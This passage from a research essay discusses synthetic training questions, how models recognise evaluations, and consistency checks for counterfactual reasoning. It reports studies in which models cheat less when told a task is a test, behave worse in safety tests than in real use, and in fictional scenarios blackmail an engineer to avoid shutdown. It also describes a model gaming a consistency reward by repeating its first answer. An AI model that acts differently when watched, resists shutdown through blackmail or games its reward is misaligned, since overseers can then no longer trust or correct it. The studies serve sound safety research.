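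It is less clear how much this changes behavior. Another forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

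By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. So a model that recognizes a synthetic question won't necessarily do better on it than on a real one. It may instead misjudge what the questioner wants, for example by treating a real question as a puzzle with one exact answer.

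*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when training closely resembles the test. The researchers, at Anthropic, used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted, which lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits.

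Training worked better on examples in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the resulting model also did better in an audit.

Neither UK AISI nor Kutasov and colleagues studied counterfactual questions, so this is evidence by analogy. It suggests that a model could score well on new synthetic worlds and still handle a family's question much as it did before. But good behavior did carry over to quite different situations when the training taught reasons as well as actions, which gives some reason for optimism. Earlier training may matter too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if their earlier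 training used documents describing different intended behavior.

### Making synthetic questions harder to recognize

Supporters of synthetic training can respond by wording the questions more naturally, as UniCo does in its prose questions. But a story that gives the exact probability of every event still doesn't sound like a question from a patient's family. More realistic questions would leave out some of the numbers, include irrelevant details, and sometimes have "the facts given don't settle this" as the correct answer.

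Mixing the training data should help more. If the mixture includes real questions that people can check, such as the program crash, the model can no longer infer from a question's natural wording that nobody will check the answer. Researchers could then test for a difference in behavior by writing the same problem once as an obvious exercise and once as an ordinary request, and comparing the model's accuracy on the two versions against the known answer. A large gap would be evidence that how carefully the model works depends on how the question looks.

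Consistency checks don't require a known answer. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a check called double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, changes one thing in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The model passes if its first and third answers agree.

In the drug problem, this check detects a model that skips abduction, but it doesn't show which equation is right. The patient actually scored 5 at a dose of 1. A model that skips abduction answers 6 for a dose of 3 and would answer 2 when asked to go back to a dose of 1, which contradicts the actual score. A model that uses Y = 2X + U answers 9 for a dose of 3 and gets back to 5, so it passes. A model that uses Y = (2 + U)X answers 15 and also gets back to 5, so it passes too.

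Lin and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and code puzzles, not on real-world counterfactuals. Models retried until their first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Retrying improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition, but on altered code problems it helped the Llama models and hurt others. Failures often came from reversing the change incorrectly. A model can also pass the check with three wrong answers.

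When the check is used as a training reward, the model can learn to get the reward by repeating its first answer, because it writes all three answers in one response. In one printed example, from a small model that the researchers deliberately trained for too long, the third question did not reverse the change at all. Stopping the training early limits this problem. Running the three steps separately and passing on only the previous answer is a stronger remedy, but it takes more computation. Separating the steps would matter especially for real counterfactuals, where the question includes what happened and a model could pass by copying it.
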